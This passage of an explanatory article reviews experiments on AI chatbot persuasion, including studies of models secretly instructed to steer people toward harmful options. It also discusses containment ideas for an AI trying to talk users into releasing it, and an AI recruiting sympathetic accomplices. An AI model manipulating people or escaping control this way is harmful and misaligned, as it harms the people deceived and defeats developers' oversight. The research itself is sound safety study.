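| The same method with leading commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

**Model size.** Across all the models, the persuasive effect grew by an average of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, doubling the 10.6-point effect of a leading model would take 10.6/1.59, or about 6.7, tenfold increases, which is nearly five million times the computing power. That extrapolation is too long to take literally, but it shows how slowly persuasiveness would grow with size alone.

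Among models that companies had already trained heavily for conversation, size had no reliable effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than the larger GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1). It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by more than the 3.2 points that the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers think the two versions differ only in the training OpenAI gave them after their initial training on text.

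Model size matters even less for single messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (PNAS, 2025), an earlier study by Kobi Hackenburg and another team, tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 Americans. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and the best models already had perfect scores for that.

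The researchers chose ten issues that left readers room to change their minds. According to *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), a first version of the study, earlier messages had measurably changed people's minds on these issues, and neither Democrats nor Republicans were already near the end of the scale. The plateau therefore reflects something about short, competent essays, which resemble each other much as campaign ads do. It doesn't extend to persuasion in general, since GPT-4.5 gained 3.6 points just from being able to reply.

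In their Science experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had almost no effect. A second method worked better. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the separate model picked the one with the largest predicted effect.

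This is the kind of search described earlier, with an imperfect judge choosing from a small pool. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. With leading commercial models, the gain was only 0.6 points. Listeners may have been closer to the limit of how far they could be persuaded, but Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavily trained models write 12 very similar drafts, so choosing the best one adds little. The study compared only drafts written under the same instructions, so a search across different approaches might gain more.

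**Instructions.** The models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence. This instruction beat seven others, including storytelling and some based on techniques that have worked for human canvassers. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, as did "deep canvassing", in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging. People may not care much for sympathetic listening from a machine, so this doesn't show that the techniques are weak when a person uses them.

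Across the eight kinds of instruction, each extra point of claim density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Rather than working like a hypnotist, the models persuaded people by telling them many things that seemed relevant.

Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6), and never more than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the model the person's own explanation of their view, and training models on people's age, sex, party and other details.

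Salvi and colleagues found a much bigger benefit, but with far fewer people, and their confidence interval for the increase in odds ran from 26% to 161%. The larger study is the better guide for political opinions. But every chatbot in it, even in the impersonal condition, could read and answer the listener's replies, so the 0.4 points is only the additional effect of a file of personal details.

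### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also used another model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts, GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the older one, but its share of false claims was nearly 13 percentage points higher. The reply-picking method lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points.

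There is only weak evidence that false claims make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, false claims also did not seem to add anything once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may make false ones because it runs out of good ones.

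The conspiracy experiments seem to conflict with this, since GPT-4o needed inaccurate claims to raise belief in conspiracies. The difference is probably due to the subject, because a persuader can make many true points for or against raising the minimum wage, and so gains little by lying, but has far fewer true points to support the claim that the moon landing was faked.

Finally, the researchers estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal information. The effect rose from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9. Among people who had disagreed with the statement beforehand, it rose from 15.2 to 26.1, enough to move someone at 25 on the scale to about the midpoint. The chatbot in these conditions made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them false, compared with 5.6 claims on average.

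If each extra claim is worth 0.3 points, those 17 additional claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points gained. This estimate is rough because it assumes that claims cause the persuasion and that the twentieth claim adds as much as the second. But it suggests that these models' persuasiveness was still limited more by how much information they could send than by how much they had about the listener.

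A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained only 36% to 42% of the original change in their views, so an initial shift of 9 points would have shrunk to between 3 and 4. The conspiracy believers in Costello's study retained all of their change for two months. Perhaps they had learned a specific reason why their theory didn't work, while people whose views on tax policy had changed slightly kept hearing about the subject from other people.

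### Voters

People have usually heard more about the main candidates in an election than about a proposed policy, so their opinions of the candidates should be harder to change. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025). Before national elections in their countries, more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates.

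In the United States in 2024, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. These shifts are small, but the average ad in the 2020 presidential race changed people's stated vote by less than a point. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

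The ceiling seems to depend on how much the listener has already heard. Few Americans could have learned much about Trump in 2024 that they didn't already know. The Canadian and Polish candidates were less familiar, so the chatbots had more to add. Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots were much less persuasive when barred from using facts. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims.

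### Do people act on it?

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to take a real action, not just move a slider on a screen. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade each person to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, tree protection or the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate site, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

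A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People in the first experiment also gave the organisation 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. When they could earn money for the organisation by clicking a screen up to 100 times, they clicked only 2.3 more times, and that result depended heavily on a single petition about child poverty. The effect looks smaller when the action is more tedious or expensive, but three kinds of action are too few to establish a pattern.

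More surprisingly, the methods that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16 percentage points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would sign raised it by 21 points, and letting the model mix all the methods raised it by 24. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight methods in the second.

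These correlations are less conclusive than they look. A correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant with 15 data points, and 0.71 with eight, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. The eight methods also produced similar numbers of signatures, so their ranking is partly due to chance. Finally, the correlations compare methods rather than people, so they don't show whether someone who changes their mind is more likely to act.

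Still, Hackenburg and colleagues found a plausible reason why the chatbots' effect on opinions didn't match their effect on signatures. The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, and got signatures mostly from people who already had. Someone who has disliked factory farming for years may only need to be told that they could sign now. This fits the earlier point that a decision takes very little information when a person is already close to making it.

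Opinion studies are a poor guide to the danger from an AI looking for accomplices, because it wouldn't need to change anyone's mind if it could find people who were already sympathetic and ask them for help at the right moment.

### When the chatbot has a hidden aim

In most of these experiments the chatbot gave reasons, even if some were false. Two groups of researchers have studied manipulation more directly.

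Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful trackers included one that probably didn't exist and one with a subscription that would eventually break the budget. People rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Some talked to a neutral assistant, and others talked to one that had their personality test results and secret instructions to steer them to a particular harmful option.

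In the financial problems, participants switched to a harmful option in about 61% of choices after a conversation with the manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant, 28% in the results and 36% in the abstract, so the manipulation added between 25 and 33 percentage points. In the emotional problems, the figures were 42% with the manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. A third assistant, which had a list of established manipulation techniques such as charm and guilt, was no more effective than the one that had only the secret aim.

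These effects are much bigger than those in the political experiments, but the choices were also much easier to influence. Participants had no money at stake and no reason to care which tracker an imaginary customer bought. The products had no brand names and participants couldn't look anything up, so nearly everything they knew came from a short description and the assistant's comments. Most of them found the manipulative assistant helpful, and they didn't know it was meant to steer their choices.

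*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by Google DeepMind, tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants judged a public policy, divided an investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. One version of the model had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. Another had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as stirring up fear or making false promises. The comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of having a neutral conversation, so the study measures the model's effect beyond that of the cards.

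The table gives the share of people who started on the other side and ended up on the side the cards or the model promoted. It also gives the share who afterwards used some of their bonus money to donate to a cause, invest, or buy a trial of the supplement.

| | One-sided cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
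| Supplements: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: put up money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: put up money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Supplements: put up money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model changed many more minds about investments than the cards did, but on supplements it beat the cards only when told to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made Gemini stiff and repetitive on health, and participants did rate it as less helpful there. The supplement cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like customer reviews. Participants changed what they did with their money less than they changed their opinions, and the difference between the model and the cards in their effect on money was too large to put down to chance only in the investment task.

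Results also differed between countries, mostly between India and the other two. Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action on policy and health, even though their existing opinions hardened less. Any single estimate of how far AI systems can move people would therefore depend on who took part.

Telling the model to manipulate made it use manipulative techniques far more often, in 30% of its replies on policy compared with 9%, but this mostly made little difference to the outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, though the researchers did not correct for testing many such links, and the model might have used guilt because a conversation was already going badly. Sabour and colleagues' list of techniques had also added nothing. Known manipulative techniques seem to add little to the persuasiveness of a fluent adviser whose aim the listener doesn't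 know.

### What short, safe experiments leave out

There are good reasons to think these experiments overstate the effect. The researchers pay people for their attention, and nobody argues the other side. After nine minutes of hearing the case for a policy, participants can guess what answer the researcher hopes for and may give it out of politeness. That may explain some of the shifts that disappear within a month, but it can't explain those that last. Outside a study, people can leave the conversation whenever they like. Only a few tests, such as a covert one on Reddit, have reached people who didn't know they were taking part.

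The participants also had little to lose. A person who would sign a petition about pigs after a seven-minute chat might need much more persuading to sign over a house. None of the experiments raised the stakes enough to show how quickly the effects disappear.

Other features make the experiments understate what a persuader could do. Ethics committees don't let researchers try to ruin anyone, so nobody has measured how often such attempts would succeed. Sabour and colleagues screened out people with mental or physical health conditions, who may be the easiest to exploit. Most participants talked to the chatbot once, for less than 15 minutes, and had no reason to trust it beforehand. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing.

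Experiments of this size can also miss rare events. If none of n people does something, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If researchers had asked all 76,977 people in the Science study to do something drastic and all had refused, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 26,000. For a chatbot with 100 million users, that would be almost 4,000 people.

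## What happens when an AI persuader is slowed to human speed?

In earlier experiments, the chatbots that persuaded people most also gave them the most information. The obvious way to test whether that mattered is to limit how many words a persuasive chatbot can use. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did this as part of four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations.

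In the first three experiments, listeners rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or a leading AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and nobody told them which. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

### The human opponents

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for people who could out-persuade the AI. They hired roughly the top tenth of 1,154 members of the public who competed in a four-round tournament to change strangers' minds. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the ten proposals they expected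 to argue best, and the study used those.

| Persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour, and £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation for results, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes, a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
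| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation for results, the same prizes, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | The same hourly pay and prizes, about £10 per conversation, 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads come from a pooled analysis of three experiments, and the last comes from the coached debaters' experiment alone. Without pooling, the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.

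The averages don't seem to hide anyone as persuasive as the AI. The best individual had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The method behind these estimates pulls each person's result towards the group average, which could hide someone exceptional. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as good as the AI.

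World champions did only a few points better than members of the public, but the AI moved the same kind of listeners further. This weakens the argument that the record of human persuaders shows a low limit on how far listeners will move. The AI's lead was larger among people who started out less favourable to the proposal. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of starting views and 3.7 for someone three quarters of the way up.

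### Coaching the debaters

Chess players have learned from programs that beat them, so debaters might learn from AI too. The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener. They could also pick any point in any past transcript and see what the AI would have written there.

The coached persuaders did become more like the AI, writing messages that were 19% longer and making about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a 54% increase. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may have achieved nothing. Knowing what the AI would say apparently didn't make them much more persuasive when they still had to type it themselves.

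### Slowing the AI down

The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words per message and began replying in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a slowed AI to the second experiment. It averaged 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before each.

Models are bad at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers reset the limit every day to bring the running average back to the target. If the target was 51 words and the model had averaged 60 in the first half of the experiment, they would ask for 42 in the second.

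The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). At normal speed, the AI had beaten the same debaters by 4.1 points.

*Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, written by a debater, calls this a more mixed picture than the headline result and says that it depends on what one considers a fair contest. The normal contest was unfair to the humans in one respect, because they had to type. They typed 54 words in 95 seconds, or 34 words per minute. Someone speaking at 160 words per minute would say about 250 words in that time, nearly as many as the AI wrote. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written text, so nobody could paste in a prepared answer. If the amount said is what matters, a champion debater might close much of the gap by speaking instead of typing.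 This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments argued aloud.

The fairness of the comparison matters less to people worried about real AI persuaders, which won't be required to write at human speed. For these people, slowing the AI is useful because it shows how much of its persuasiveness remains at lower bandwidth.

### What the cut in bandwidth did

The earlier estimate of about six bits per word lets us put both versions of the AI on the same scale. We calculated the effects below by adding and subtracting the leads measured in the second experiment.

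| | Normal AI | Slowed AI | Normal ÷ slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 55 | 5.3 |
| Bits per reply | 1,760 | 330 | 5.3 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 37 | 12 | 3.1 |
| Persuasive effect in points | 13.8 | 9.6 | 1.4 |

Slowing the AI cut its words per reply more than fivefold, but its persuasive effect fell by only about 30%. In a conversation with six replies, roughly the median number of turns, the slowed AI wrote 330 words, which is about a page of text, or 2,000 bits. It moved people by nearly 10 points on a political question and was almost four times as persuasive per word as the normal AI.

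Part of the reason is that the slowed AI wrote more densely. A persuader with less room can cut filler before it cuts claims. This one used a fifth as many words but made a third as many claims, so it made about 1.7 times as many claims per hundred words.

Cutting the text by a factor of 5.3 is equivalent to halving it about 2.4 times. If each halving had the same proportional effect, each would have left 0.7^(1/2.4) = 86% of the persuasion, a loss of 14%. This gives a rough idea of how persuasion changes with length over a modest range, but two measurements can't establish a curve, and this one would predict an absurd 4-point effect from a one-word reply.

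It also suggests that an AI would gain little by saying even more. At the average reading speed of 238 words per minute, one 294-word reply takes 74 seconds to read, and six take more than seven minutes. Listeners already spent about half the conversation reading, if they read everything. An AI that filled all 14 minutes with text could deliver about 3,300 words, less than twice as many, and by the same rough rule this would add only about 2 points. The AI beat the humans because they typed too slowly to fill the available reading time. Once that time is full, the reader can't take in any more, so the low bandwidth of language does limit this method of persuasion.

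### Did the claims do the persuading?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive than humans because it made more checkable claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was about equally strong among the human groups alone and the AI groups alone. When the researchers analyzed the number of claims and the number of words together, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion.

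Listeners' ratings are consistent with this. When the AI was slowed, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it fell by only 6 or 7 points, and they found the slowed AI more human.

Counting only accurate claims gave a weaker fit (R² = 0.75), which suggests that false claims also helped persuade listeners. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up, so listeners seem to have been poor at noticing false claims.

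But the researchers randomized speed and length, not the number of claims, which changed as a result, along with everything else that changes when an AI writes less. An R² of 0.89 is also less impressive across 13 group averages than across thousands of individuals, because averaging removes most of the noise.

The claims account also fits poorly with the study's own numbers. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The slowed AI made about 12 and was equally persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters were doing something that counting claims doesn't capture. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared humans with AI, including the slowed AI, at equal numbers of claims, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive, though the difference could be due to chance. *Gradual disempowerment from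 AI in competitive debating* describes a similar match in which a human gave fewer facts than an older debating machine but framed them better.

The study can't show why more claims would persuade people more, and the reason affects how much a narrow channel would protect them. Each claim might add a little. People might also treat a long list of reasons as a sign of a good case, without weighing the reasons themselves. Or perhaps only one claim in twenty matters to a given listener, and making more claims raises the chance of including it. In that case, a persuader who already knew which claim mattered could send it alone, and a narrow channel would hardly hinder them. If people need to hear a long list, even a persuader who knew them perfectly would have to provide one.

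### Was it the length or the delay?

The slowed AI wrote less and made people wait, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and delay. Other studies have varied length and delay separately, but on different tasks.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, revisited their experiments in which a chatbot argues against a conspiracy theory that someone believes, and removed one feature at a time. Telling the model to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive roughly halved the length of its replies but did not substantially weaken the effect. Replacing the conversation with a single tailored message did not substantially weaken it either, but telling the model to persuade without facts or arguments did.

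This result fits the rough rule above, although it looks like evidence against the importance of length. Halving the text should reduce the effect by about 14%. The researchers designed the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% reduction, so they could easily have missed one of 14%. Their result still shows that facts matter more than length for debunking, where one good counterargument may be enough to discredit a theory.

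Delay alone probably doesn't make a message less convincing. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each answer from a chatbot. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer, many of whom assumed the AI was deliberating. If a 92-second delay has the same effect, it may even have helped the slowed AI.

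In ordinary use, delay mainly makes people leave. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on a French government website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. Answers slowed by congestion won about as many votes as faster ones, but each doubling of the wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. The listeners in the persuasion experiments were paid, which gave them a reason to sit through a minute and a half of silence that most people at home wouldn't have.

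### Asking for money

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After about ten minutes of conversation, each listener could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Claude was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

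People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Claude raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the study overstates this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donations. That seems right, since the money was a bonus people had only just received, and nobody had to set up a monthly payment or find a bank card. Canvassers who have spent years asking for real commitments face to face may have skills that this task didn't use. The result does show that Claude's advantage extends beyond ratings on a scale, but it doesn't show that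 speed was the reason, because the experiment didn't include a slowed AI.

### What was left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments re-rated the proposals, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave from a new bonus.

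After ten months, the AI's remaining effect was small, at 1.9 points, but this was about a seventh of its original effect, at least as large a share as the humans kept. That is evidence against the suspicion that the AI's speed makes its persuasion wear off faster. The suspicion is plausible because long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. The follow-up wasn't part of the original plan, and it covered a single conversation in each case. An AI that can talk to the same person repeatedly could maintain its influence even if the effect of each conversation fades.

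### Could we limit the channel on purpose?

If saying less makes an AI less persuasive, perhaps developers could make AI safer by restricting how much it says. The 55-word experiment suggests that reducing the AI's persuasive effect by about 30% would mean users lose more than 80% of the text. The AI could also make up for the lost words by holding five conversations instead of one.

A much tighter limit might work better. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an Oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume the worst case, in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and some possible answer would trick its users into releasing it. They propose estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter answers. In the extreme case, the Oracle can say only yes or no.

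Nobody has measured how short a message has to be to be safe, and the limit must depend on the reader and the situation. In the paper's example, people consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, which is less information than one ordinary English word carries, but the slowed AI sent 330 bits per reply.

Short answers can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose users have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer, and they ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. Even if each half is safe alone, the two together could form a dangerous 10-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want each Oracle to optimize only its reward for the current answer, and users to settle that reward before asking the next question. A chatbot that remembers its users and talks to them every day is very far from this design.

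Even one short answer can do harm if people act on it. If an Oracle names the company whose shares will rise most next week, its users may buy the shares and make the price rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design avoids this by removing the Oracle's incentive to manipulate readers. The Oracle's answers can be any length, but it gets a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads the answer and an automatic system checks it against what happened.

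People concerned about AI systems manipulating their own developers have suggested milder restrictions. One is to allow fewer than one message every four minutes, with an hour's break after each hour. Without a cap on length, this would do little, because 294 words every four minutes is still 74 words a minute, about twice the debaters' rate. Another is to have a weaker model reword everything the AI writes. That might remove a strange phrase that worked like an optical illusion, but it would leave the facts and arguments in place, and those seem to be what persuades people. Rewording the user's messages as well makes more sense, because it would limit what the AI can learn by hiding clues about who the user is.

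Some of these proposals also limit a new model to text at first and add images, sound and video later. Text is a good place to start because it is the easiest medium to inspect and record, but it isn't obviously less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found video only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages. People also read faster than anyone comfortably speaks, so a chatbot that switched from text to voice would deliver fewer words per minute.

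Restricting what an AI may say looks more promising than restricting how much it says. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o was much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when instructed to use only accurate information. They also found that a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. A truth requirement mostly weakens bad arguments, whereas a word limit weakens good ones too. But a model can still use accurate facts selectively, and a fraudster won't instruct it to be accurate.

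Limits on length are most useful where a short answer is enough. An AI that checks software for faults could report only "pass" or "fail", which would leave it no room to argue with the engineer who reads the result. It would still decide which software passed, and over a thousand checks it could send up to a thousand bits.

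## Do these effects appear outside experiments?

Nearly everyone in the experiments described so far had agreed to listen, and researchers usually paid them to. Outside experiments, a persuader has to find listeners first. Political campaigns are a good place to see how much this matters, because political scientists were measuring the effects of human campaigning long before chatbots could hold a conversation.

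### What human campaigns achieve

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In a typical one, a campaign wrote to, phoned or visited some voters and left a random control group alone. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in a general election was zero. They found only two exceptions. Contact long before the election sometimes changed voters' minds, but the effect faded. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters.

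Advertising works slightly better on people who have to watch it. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, testing 49 ads on 34,000 people. The average ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale, or just over one point on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect on vote choice was less than one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. The effects were about equally small for Democrats, Republicans, independents and people in battleground states. Inattention can't explain this, since these people did see the ads. Most of them had probably already heard so much about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump that another short video added almost nothing.

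Long conversations on the doorstep have done better. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested deep canvassing in Miami, where canvassers spent about ten minutes listening to voters and swapping stories with them about prejudice against transgender people. Voters' feelings towards transgender people warmed by about 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and the change lasted at least three months. But only 501 of the 1,825 voters in the study came to the door.

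Kalla and Broockman ran a larger follow-up with 6,869 voters, published in 2020, and found smaller effects. In the experiment on immigration, canvassers who only made arguments had no effect, while those who also exchanged stories shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be a shift of 2 points. Chatbots, by contrast, changed opinions most when they used facts.

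### Ads made with AI in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had counted at least 164 AI-made ads, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Known spending had reached $137 million by late October (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). The final total was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads.

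The Republicans then lost badly. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (faked videos of people doing or saying things they never did), won the Senate race in Texas. Republican strategists say that campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

This is poor evidence about AI persuasion in either direction, because the software only replaces an attack ad's camera crew and perhaps its scriptwriter. The viewer still gets the same half minute of video and can't reply. In the experiments where AI beat people, it held conversations of ten minutes or so and made dozens of claims fitted to what the listener had just said. A cheaper way to make videos gives us no reason to expect better results than Coppock and his colleagues found.

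The count also misses a lot, because the Wesleyan Media Project finds AI-made ads through news reports, disclaimers and visible signs in the video. The count would not include an ad that a language model wrote and a human crew filmed.

### Chatbots that text voters

A few campaigns tried something closer to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who used chatbots to text voters. The chatbots work from material the campaign approved. They can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

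Tadepalli, citing the CBS report, says that one campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and that 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. That comes to about 2 to 3 long conversations for every 1,000 voters targeted.

Other campaigns had similar results. In a race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, a group supporting Chris Taylor used a chatbot to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000 responded, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. That is about 0.9%. Marty Santalucia, whose firm sells AI texting, says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that 5 to 10% of people respond. He also says the firm sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about one conversation per 100 texts. Both figures could be true if each person got several texts.

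These rates are weak evidence of how well the AI converses. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human writes and sends the opening text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over only when somebody answers. So most people who didn't reply had seen only a text written by a human. One Ohio voter, who got up to five political texts a day, said they made her "super, super annoyed".

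### Paying people a dollar to talk

Chen, Kalla and colleagues at Yale University measured the same problem more carefully in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). They divide political persuasion into two steps, because people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Most research on AI covers only the second step.

Chen and colleagues ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people and found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign ads. In the first experiment, both the chatbot and a teacher's three-minute video raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. Newer models have since become more persuasive than campaign ads, according to *Benchmarking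 Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested seven of them on two issues.

To study the other step, they bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. They then offered people $1 each to take part. Of the 8,253 users who saw that ad, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two. Even with the offer of payment, then, fewer than 1 in 100 of these users discussed politics with the AI beyond a first message, though a larger payment might have persuaded more of them.

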